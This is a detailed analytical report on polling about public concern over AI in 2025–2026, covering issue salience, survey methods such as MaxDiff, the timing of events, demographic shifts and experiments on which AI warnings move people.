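Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In early January 2026, just after the year this report covers, fewer than 0.5% of people gave an answer in that category, according to Gallup (2026). The share reached 1% in April, then fell below 0.5% again from May to July. The July poll interviewed 1,200 adults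 by phone, so after weighting, fewer than six gave an answer in that category.

The share returned to 1% in August and stayed there in September, according to Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*. That could be the start of a rise, but a change from "below 0.5%" to "1%" can be as small as 0.4% to 0.6%.

Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading concerns. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people aged 15 and over took part in each country, and that Americans most often named politics, which came first in only eight other countries.

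Some concern about AI may be counted in other categories. A person who blames AI for layoffs might say "unemployment", and someone angry about a new data centre might say "electricity". In Gallup's June 2026 figures, 3% named unemployment, 1% energy and fewer than 0.5% technology, so the total would be only about 5% even if all of those people had AI in mind. Another 14% named inflation or the cost of living. Some of them may have been thinking of data centres and power bills, but Gallup's categories don't show how many.

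### Rankings against a list

The best ranking from 2025 comes from the Seismic Foundation's June survey of five countries, which used samples designed to represent each country. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. They call these respondents "unprompted", presumably meaning that the survey had not yet singled out AI, since respondents had to see it named to rank it.

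The Seismic Foundation campaigns on the risks of AI, and it called the public "ready to mobilize" in the headline announcing its results. A low ranking for AI doesn't help that case, so there is little reason to suspect the foundation of exaggerating how low AI ranked.

American voters gave AI a similarly low position a year later. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked them to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. The table compares some of the results with Gallup's from the same month:

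| Issue | Named without a list (Gallup) | Biggest issue, from a list (Echelon) | Biggest or second biggest (Echelon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 14% | 29% | 46% |
| Immigration | 9% | 7% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| Crime | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Environment and climate change | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| AI (technology in general at Gallup) | Under 0.5% | 1% | 4% |
| Abortion | 1% | 2% | 2% |

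Echelon's 4% for AI is close to the result of The Argument's poll, in which 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, although the two pollsters used different lists of issues.

AI can rank much higher when people have more choices and the question is about the future. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security. This is compatible with the much lower American figures, because someone can think AI will become a serious problem by 2031 and still consider prices the biggest problem today.

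### Is AI a bigger issue than guns, climate change or abortion?

In spring 2026, two accounts of AI's political importance appeared to conflict. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, citing polling by Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said that AI and data centres don't rise to the top of the list when you simply ask people what is on their minds.

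AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in the original report, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Gizmodo also gave that ranking, but well below the headline. An issue can outrank guns, climate change and abortion and still be far from the top, because few Americans consider any of those the country's main problem. In Gallup's July poll, 1% of people named abortion, 1% named the environment, and fewer than 0.5% named guns.

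Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a set of slides for the climate coalition America Is All In, gives the wording of the question: "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" The question is about the country, so "election issue" was Gizmodo's interpretation. The slides rank AI 30th out of 40 issues and describe it as "below average in importance". AI is eleventh from the bottom in both rankings.

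Blue Rose used MaxDiff, in which people choose repeatedly from small sets of issues. This can rank issues very differently from a question that allows only one choice. In an invented example, 10% of voters consider abortion the most important of 40 issues, the other 90% put it near the bottom, and everybody puts AI in the middle. If voters can choose only one issue, abortion gets 10% and AI gets nothing. In a MaxDiff test, AI would rank well above abortion, because 90% of voters would prefer it whenever the two appeared together.

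Echelon's results show a small version of the same effect. More voters named abortion than AI as the biggest issue, but AI moved ahead once they could add a second choice. Climate change stayed ahead of AI on Echelon's combined measure, so the two firms disagree about that comparison. But the gap is only two points, and Echelon's option also covered the environment, which may have attracted more people.

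MaxDiff is therefore good for detecting issues that many people consider fairly important. The share of people who put an issue first is usually more useful for predicting how they will vote, and for AI that share was still tiny.

Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. This is the best evidence that people came to care more about AI between early 2025 and early 2026, because Blue Rose tracks many issues in the same way and can compare how they changed. But AI started near the bottom, where an issue has the most room to rise, and some of the rise could have come from other issues losing importance.

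The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology think tank, dismissed the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) notes that the last slide tests which messages increase support for Democrats, and that one tested script claimed AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF also objects to questions that make people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while they eliminate jobs. These objections to the report's policy findings are fair, but they don't apply to the ranking, which came from a neutral question.

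ITIF also complains, less convincingly, that the poll primed people with emotional language about an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked whether America was rigged. It asked about AI in separate surveys in January and March 2026, so the earlier question could not have primed those answers.

### How wide is the gap between concern and salience?

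In April 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The same month, 1% told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. Even if everyone in that 1% was afraid of extinction, the share of concerned people who named the issue would be only

$$\frac{1\%}{45\%} \approx 2\%$$

Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the 1% could be as high as 1.5%, which would raise the result to about 3%. If the calculation includes only the 18% who were "very concerned" about extinction, the result is still at most about 8%. So if the two samples represent the same public, at least nine in ten people who were very concerned about AI ending humanity would have named some other problem, or none, in Gallup's poll about the country. That assumption is only roughly true, because one sample is a volunteer panel and the other is a random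 phone sample.

People may mean what they say about AI causing extinction even if few call it the top problem, because other threats have similar gaps. In April 2023, 52% were concerned about climate change ending the human race, and 53% about a pandemic doing so. Three years later, only 1% told Gallup that the environment was the top problem, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases or viruses. People seem to answer Gallup with problems that are happening now, which leaves out most future disasters.

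There is also a wide gap between how many people worry about AI's everyday effects and how many name them as the country's main problem. In YouGov's April poll, 45% of Americans were *very* concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 2% told Gallup that month that unemployment, from any cause, was the country's main problem. Because the gap exists for both everyday and catastrophic worries, it is poor evidence of which drove public concern in 2025, though it does show that neither had become a national priority.

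### Does AI affect how people vote?

AI also ranked behind other issues in questions about voting. In an open-ended question whose results the Pew Research Center (2026) published in July, registered voters named the one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss, and economic issues came first. The day before the midterms, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. In the exit poll CBS News (2026) published, voters who had to choose one top issue most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

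The evidence for 2025 comes from election results. Fortune (2025) reported signs of an AI backlash in that November's state and local elections, and argued that anger about electricity bills, which voters increasingly linked to data centres, had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. That is plausible, but voters were also unhappy about many other prices, and election results can't show how many of them would have voted differently if no data centres were being built.

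A poll can also miss votes that AI influences. A woman who votes against an incumbent because her electricity bill has doubled will probably tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living, even if she blames a data centre for the increase.

### Is AI part of a wider set of grievances?

Trippenbach and colleagues think this kind of overlap explains AI's low ranking. They argue that most people see AI as part of "a complex of social, technological, and economic factors" that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. In the Seismic survey, people with lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects, while better-off people were more often optimistic. A separate survey by Edelman, a communications firm, found that poorer people also trust institutions less and feel more aggrieved. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people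 who think the system works against them see AI as part of it.

Seismic's own data give the argument some support. Across the five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. But the link between AI and wider grievances depends on combining two surveys of different people. People with lower incomes could also worry more about AI because they have less secure jobs, or because they use it less. A better test would measure distrust of institutions and concern about AI in the same people, then check whether the two are still correlated among people with similar incomes.

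Blue Rose similarly claims that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". In its December 2025 survey, 64% of people agreed that America was rigged for the elite, and in March 2026, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. Those figures also come from different samples, so they don't show that the same people hold both views or connect them.

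A follow-up survey in Sweden only partly fits the theory that people's largest existing grievances determine what they fear from AI. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, found that Swedes considered war and terrorism, and crime and violence, society's biggest problems, and expected AI to make both worse. But they were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment.

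The theory is also convenient for Seismic. If AI belongs to a set of familiar grievances, campaigners can raise its importance by talking about jobs and family life. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend doing this, partly because of their own message test.

### Why do some voters put AI near the top?

The most direct way to find out which worries lead some voters to prioritise AI would be to ask them, but a normal poll of 1,000 people would reach only about 50 such voters. The Argument polled 3,008 voters, about 180 of whom put AI in their top two issues, so Jain's figures allow an indirect check.

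About 2% of all voters in that poll both put AI in their top two and called human extinction from AI likely. Since 6% put AI in their top two, about a third of AI-focused voters thought extinction likely:

$$\frac{2\%}{6\%} \approx 33\%$$

Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. So most voters who prioritised AI probably did not think it was likely to end humanity, and they were not clearly more likely to think so than voters in general (27%). This counts against the idea that people prioritise AI because they fear extinction, but not conclusively, because someone can think extinction unlikely and still care about AI mainly because of that risk. Others may choose AI because they are enthusiastic about it and want the country to build it faster.

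Blue Rose Research emphasises fear of job losses, a common alternative explanation, but its figures measure how concerned people are when a pollster raises the subject. In March 2026, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while only 52% were concerned about losing a job in that time for any reason. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in answers about extinction, so the 56% is a poor guide to how many people think about AI and their jobs unprompted.

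There is more evidence about what campaigns think will move voters. Between January and early September 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, and data centres accounted for the largest share of their AI policies, according to a Washington Post analysis described in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Both Republicans and Democrats campaigned against data centres.

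PBS reports that opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% between two Annenberg polls in 2026, which is far more than chance would explain. The objections were mostly about everyday matters. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) identifies electricity rates, water use and job creation as the main concerns, and finds them among supporters of both parties.

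Data centres affect some places much more than others, so candidates could have good reasons to spend heavily on the issue even if it barely appears in national rankings. For example, if 5% of a country's voters lived in areas where companies want to build, and 30% of those voters named a planned data centre as their top issue, only 1.5% of voters nationally would name it. It could still easily decide the elections in those areas.

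## Does the timing of events in 2025 point to a cause?

The timing of events rules out some popular explanations for the rise in concern but does not identify a cause. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in late June 2025. This rise came before the year's most publicised lawsuit over a chatbot, its best-known book about extinction and its main open letter against superintelligence. Almost half of it came before any of the events that people usually credit.

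### Six candidate events

| Date in 2025 | Event | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could escape human control within a few years | Loss of control |
| 28 May | Axios published an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | Jobs |
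| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide | Children and mental health |
| 16 September | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Extinction |
| 22 October | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Superintelligence Statement | Superintelligence |
| 4 November | Democrats won the elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, where electricity prices had been a major issue | Energy bills |

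The elections were more an effect of anger about electricity bills than a cause of it. Electricity prices rose gradually, and deepfakes, chatbots in schools and layoffs also spread gradually, so none of them has a single date when it should have changed people's minds about AI. Comparing dates is therefore a better test of sudden causes than of gradual ones.

### Which events could the surveys have registered?

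The table shows which events happened between YouGov's polls on AI and society, since an event can affect only the polls conducted after it. It leaves out the August 2025 poll because its negative share can only be roughly estimated.

| Period between polls | Events in the period | Change in share expecting negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 to 5 March 2025 | None of the six | +6 |
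| 7 March to 23 April 2025 | *AI 2027* | +1 |
| 25 April to 27 June 2025 | Amodei's warning | +6 |
| 30 June 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Lawsuit, book, statement and elections | +2 |
| 10 January to 31 March 2026 | None of the six | −3 |

A change between two of these polls has to exceed about 5.6 points to be statistically significant. Only the two six-point rises exceed that, and barely. One of them came in a period with none of the six events.

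Other events may have soured opinion on AI in the winter of 2024–25. In December 2024, YouGov found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. By March 2025 the figure was 65%, and it has stayed close to that since. During those months President Trump returned to office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that caused a fall in American technology shares. But the increase is measured from the December sample, whose respondents may have been unusually relaxed about AI.

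*AI 2027* does not seem to have changed general opinion. YouGov's figure was only one point higher after *AI 2027* came out than before. The share of people who said that AI did more harm than good was lower in Gallup's survey of 5–12 May than in 2023. Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed people on 9–15 June, after both *AI 2027* and Amodei's warning, and found no more concern than in the previous August.

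*AI 2027* is more plausible as a cause of the fear of extinction, which rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. Of the three events that were mainly about catastrophe, it is the only one that came early enough. The book and the statement came later, and concern had risen only two more points by April 2026. But six points is about 16 million American adults, probably far more than read the long online scenario, so it would have had to reach most of them through news, videos and conversation.

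Fear of extinction had also been as common in 2023. YouGov (2023) found 43% of Americans concerned about it on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. If people worry more about extinction whenever AI is prominent in the news, *AI 2027* was one of many possible triggers.

### Did Amodei's warning make people worry about jobs?

The timing of Amodei's warning about employment could explain YouGov's second six-point rise, but YouGov's June results don't suggest that the warning had made people more worried about jobs. In April 2025, 34% of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI, compared with 35% in June. The share expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 40% to 31%, though the June figure may be an outlier.

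The longer-term evidence is more favourable. In April 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and in April 2026, 64% did. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar rise, from 56% to 70%, in the share expecting fewer job opportunities. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance, and the first poll in each pair was taken before Amodei spoke.

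Amodei may have contributed to this, but about ten months passed between his interview and the later polls. In that time, other executives made similar predictions, companies announced layoffs, and graduates had trouble finding work. The poll closest to the middle of that period is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. It found in mid-December 2025 that 69% of registered voters agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. That suggests much of the pessimism already existed by the end of the year, but the poll used an agree/disagree question, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

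### Did opinion change after August?

Several pollsters asked about AI in the last four months of 2025, but most of their questions had not been asked earlier that year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed people on 7–16 October, after the lawsuit and the book, and mainly compared its results with those from 2022. The Yahoo/YouGov poll that Android Central described began on 23 October, the day after the Superintelligence Statement, so few respondents can have had long to think about the statement.

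Two reports from December don't show whether people had felt differently in the summer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that people liked plans for data centres best when the plans protected consumers from both high costs and environmental damage.

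The best evidence on the autumn events is YouGov's poll of 8–10 January 2026, in which 49% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, two points more than in June. If the lawsuit, the book, the statement and the elections had greatly changed the public's view of AI, the increase should have been larger. The poll took place while Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was in the news for producing "undressed" images of real people. That may have made some answers more negative, in which case the autumn events would account for even less of the increase.

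The evidence that those events reduced optimism about AI looks stronger if the comparison starts in August instead of June. In YouGov's poll of 8–11 August, two weeks before the lawsuit, 32% of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society. By January 2026 this had fallen to 26%, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant. However, the share rose and fell between polls, and averaging them almost removes the drop. The June and August polls average 29%, and the two polls in 2026 average 28.5%. So either the autumn events had no lasting effect on optimism, or something else cancelled it out.

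An earlier case also counts against the idea that the Raine lawsuit changed opinion of AI as a whole. In October 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. YouGov's most favourable reading came about five weeks later. The Raine case may have had a larger effect because it involved ChatGPT, which is much more widely used.

The Raine lawsuit could still have raised a narrower worry, that AI will worsen mental health problems. Strong concern about this rose by ten points between March 2025 and April 2026, probably after June. Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus group participants repeatedly mentioned Raine and Setzer as examples of the worst that AI could do. But strong concern about declining human oversight rose just as much, and a teenager's suicide is less likely to explain that increase.

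### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after three major events of 2023: the Center for AI Safety's statement, the open letter calling for a pause, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside coverage of suicides linked to AI. They argue that people respond to stories they can imagine happening to their own families, and that extinction is too abstract for that.

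This is good evidence that the suicide stories attracted unusual interest. It is weaker evidence that few people were interested in extinction, because Google Trends shows only relative popularity. It gives the highest point on a chart a score of 100 and scales everything else to match. For example, if searches about a suicide peaked at 100,000 in one week, a term with 400 searches a week would score less than 1.

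The choice of search terms also matters, because people who heard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would probably search for its title or authors rather than "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues finished their paper by 10 November, so their data could cover at most 19 days after the Superintelligence Statement.

Other events may have contributed to the rise in searches for "AI regulation". State attorneys general were pressing AI companies about children's safety in late August, and new campaign funds were preparing to oppose candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Students also return to school around then and look things up for assignments. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

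Polls on regulation only partly fit their account. The share of Americans who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 38% in April 2025 to 48% in April 2026, a period that includes the lawsuit. But it had already risen from 34% to 41% between December 2024 and March 2025, when hardly anyone was searching for "AI regulation".

A count of news stories by theme would be more relevant here than search data, because it would show what people were likely to have seen rather than what they looked for. But neither can prove what changed anyone's mind. People can follow a news story closely without changing their opinion of AI, and others may change their minds after talking to a friend, without searching for anything. Public concern can also influence news coverage, since editors have reason to publish more about subjects that already worry their readers.

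### Was it a change in the national mood?

Americans did not become more pessimistic about the country while their views of AI worsened, which is evidence against general unhappiness as the cause. The share who thought the country was on the wrong track was 59% in early December 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and 58% on 27–30 June 2025, the same dates as YouGov's AI survey (YouGov, 2025). The share who thought it was heading in the right direction rose from 25% to 35%.

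A stable total could hide opposite changes in the two parties. When a new president takes office, his supporters usually become happier with the country and his opponents less happy. If opinions of AI followed the same pattern, they should have worsened mainly among Democrats and people who voted for Kamala Harris. To test this, the next table shows the share of each group expecting AI to have negative effects on society, averaged over two polls at each end of the period to reduce noise.

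| Group | March and April 2025 | January and April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40.5% | 47.5% | +7 |
| Democrats | 42% | 49.5% | +7.5 |
| Independents | 44.5% | 49% | +4.5 |
| Republicans | 36% | 43% | +7 |
| Harris voters | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Trump voters | 39% | 43.5% | +4.5 |
| Aged 18–29 | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Aged 30–44 | 36% | 43% | +7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 46% | 48% | +2 |
| Aged 65 and over | 48.5% | 47% | −1.5 |

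Republicans became more negative by about as much as Democrats, and Trump voters by slightly more than Harris voters. With samples this small, the true change could have differed between the parties by as much as 10 points, but the data show no sign of the partisan pattern that the change of president should have produced.

Pew Research Center's surveys fit the partisan explanation better. In June 2025, Pew found that Democrats had caught up with Republicans, who had previously been more concerned about AI. In YouGov's polls, the share describing themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI barely changed between March 2025 and April 2026 among either Democrats (53% to 54%) or Republicans (44% to 45%). The two pollsters could both be right if most of the partisan change happened before March 2025, around the election and the inauguration.

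The overall figure rose more than the figure for either candidate's voters, so the increase must have been largest among people who voted for neither. Most of them probably did not vote at all, and many are young, which fits the most striking result in the table.

### Why did young adults change most?

Negative expectations rose by 20 points among adults under 30 and hardly at all among people over 45. For an age group of this size, a change above about 8 points is significant. A cause that affected everyone equally would not produce this pattern.

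Electricity bills are therefore an unlikely cause of the overall rise, since older people are more likely to pay them. The increase was also 5.5 points in each of YouGov's three income bands, although higher bills hurt poorer households most. One might expect the Raine lawsuit to have worried parents of teenagers most, many of whom are in their forties and fifties.

Worries about jobs fit the age pattern better. Amodei's warning was about entry-level work, which matters most to people starting their careers. In December 2024, 38% of workers under 30 were already concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 25% of older workers. Gallup later found that both young adults and people aged 45 to 59 had become more pessimistic about jobs, but only the younger group became much more negative about AI in YouGov's polls. Pessimism about jobs may therefore turn people against AI only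 if they still have to find one.

### More use, or less trust?

Quinnipiac's polls already suggested that greater use of AI can't easily explain the rise, and YouGov's figures allow a rough calculation. In June 2025, 32% of Americans used AI at least weekly, and 27% of those users expected negative effects on society. For the total to be 47%, about 56% of everyone else must have expected them. Weekly use then grew by nine points between March 2025 and April 2026, from 28% to 37%. If people's views had depended only on how often they used AI, the negative share should have changed by about

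$$0.09 \times (27 - 56) \approx -2.6 \text{ points}$$

Instead it rose by six. Some of the new users may have started reluctantly, for example because an employer required it, and may not have shared earlier users' enthusiasm.

Seeing other people use AI may affect opinions of it differently from using it. In March 2026, YouGov found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it expected entirely or mostly negative effects on society. They may dislike what they see, such as fake videos or a colleague's careless emails, or they may avoid AI because they already disliked it.

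In March 2025, half of young adults used AI at least weekly, compared with 9% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults then became much more negative about AI. YouGov's published results don't break down each age group by how often people use AI, so they can't show whether users or non-users changed more.

Distrust of technology companies is harder to test as a cause. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly and, in the same survey, more likely to say AI does more harm than good. The two changes could have a common cause, or one could have led to the other. YouGov's results only modestly support distrust of companies as an explanation. Strong concern about AI concentrating power in technology companies rose by three points between March 2025 and April 2026, slightly less than the average rise for the harms on YouGov's list.

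### What would separate the explanations?

More frequent polls would help, but they would have to be large. To detect a three-point change between two polls, each needs the equivalent of

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}130$$

people in an unweighted random sample. With weighting like YouGov's, that means about 3,800 respondents per poll, more than three times as many as YouGov usually interviews. A monthly survey of that size could show whether opinion changed in the weeks after a particular event or had already been changing before it.

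Civiqs collected its written answers between April and August 2025, while opinion of AI was worsening. Sorting them by week might also help, because it would show whether more people mentioned jobs after 28 May, or mentioned AI acting on its own after 3 April. This would be a better test than comparing polls taken months apart, because few other things change from one week to the next.

To tell whether distrust of technology companies, use of AI or partisanship made people more negative about AI, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly. If distrust was the cause, people who lost trust in the companies should have become more negative about AI afterwards, whatever their party and however often they used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two rounds of interviews come close to this design and divide their results by party, age and use of AI, but both took place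 in 2026, after most of the change in YouGov's polls.

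## Which warnings move people in experiments?

In experiments, warnings about extinction make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but they have come last when researchers tested which warnings would get people to act. Warnings about jobs came first in an American test, and warnings about environmental harm came first in a British one.

Experiments avoid the main weakness of comparing dates. If researchers decide at random who reads a warning, readers and non-readers should be alike in every other way, so any difference in their answers comes from the warning or from chance. The conclusions still depend on what the researchers measured. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked mainly at what people believed about AI's risks. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. Social Change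 Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, measured willingness to act and gave people a real petition to sign.

### Do extinction stories make people more worried?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not decide afterwards which results to treat as tests.

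Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's threats to humanity's survival, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject matter.

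Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. The adjusted P value is the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant.

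| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
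| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Extinction headlines clearly raised people's sense of what AI could do on the five-point scale, but the effect was modest. The average rise was 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had chosen an answer one step higher and the rest had not moved. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could have been chance.

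Only one result gave much support to the idea that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. This drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. The uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A distraction effect as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely, though a very small one is possible.

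If anything, the February results suggest that alarming stories about one danger can make people gloomier about others. That would fit the broad rise in strong concern that YouGov found between 2025 and 2026. But the effect was smaller in June and no longer significant after the correction.

The wording of the capability question limits what we can conclude from the main finding. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a high rating without expecting the problem to happen. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, and added separate questions about each. Oddly, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, although human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they gave extinction a lower impact rating because they did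 not expect it to happen.

A survey experiment also can't show whether extinction warnings distract governments, research funders or regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes this point about the study. It accepts that the results count against distraction in individuals, but treats the warnings' effect on institutions as an open question. An official with a fixed budget has to choose between problems, even if survey participants can worry about all of them.

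Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. But their article focuses on beliefs, so its findings are about concern rather than willingness to act.

### Longer and stronger warnings

A talk gives people far more time to absorb an argument than five headlines do, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger change after one. In March 2026, people at Harvard University attended a talk, a conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the event, they estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

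People who knew little about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most, with 60% raising them and nobody lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. This suggests that the argument can persuade people who have not heard it before, which would matter for a public that has mostly given extinction little thought.

But this audience was unusual, with a median starting estimate of 50%. The event also had no control group, and attendees may have wanted to be agreeable after spending an evening with the speaker. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people.

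A pilot study by Wilson tested something closer to ordinary reading, a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterward, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Because participants reported their own change, they could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for, and they may have misremembered how worried they were before reading. Hoes and Gilardi avoided the memory problem by comparing readers with a control group, and found a smaller effect.

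### How the American message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from several online panels. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The interviews ended the day before the Future of Life Institute published its Superintelligence Statement.

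In this MaxDiff test, each person picked the most and least compelling of four random messages on each of 15 screens. On average, each person therefore saw each message

$$\frac{15 \times 4}{18} \approx 3.3 \text{ times}$$

Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such a test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

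A hypothetical message that appeared 3,500 times would score about +0.17 if people picked it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 600 times. A score of zero means people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

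That ranking cannot show that extinction messages have no effect. Respondents picked one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message on every screen, so the scores average about zero, and some must be negative even if every message works. The test also lacked a group that saw no message, which researchers need to measure whether a message has any effect.

Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 8% after seeing one about extinction, and 10% after seeing one about jobs. The extinction message would quadruple signatures but could easily rank last in MaxDiff, which only compares messages with each other. It could also rank last by the same margin if none of the messages had any effect.

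The test also relied on people's predictions of what would motivate them, which can be wrong. A field trial avoids this problem by recording how people respond to real appeals. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one that showed different Facebook advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some urged people to act and others invited them politely, so the researchers could compare how well each kind encouraged people to engage. A similar trial of warnings about AI would be a better guide than MaxDiff scores to which warnings move people to act.

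### Three sentences per theme

The score for each theme also depends on how well the researchers wrote its three messages. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It begins by praising AI, then describes a private experience without saying what anyone should do about it. Without that message, the theme's average rises to about zero, a middling score.

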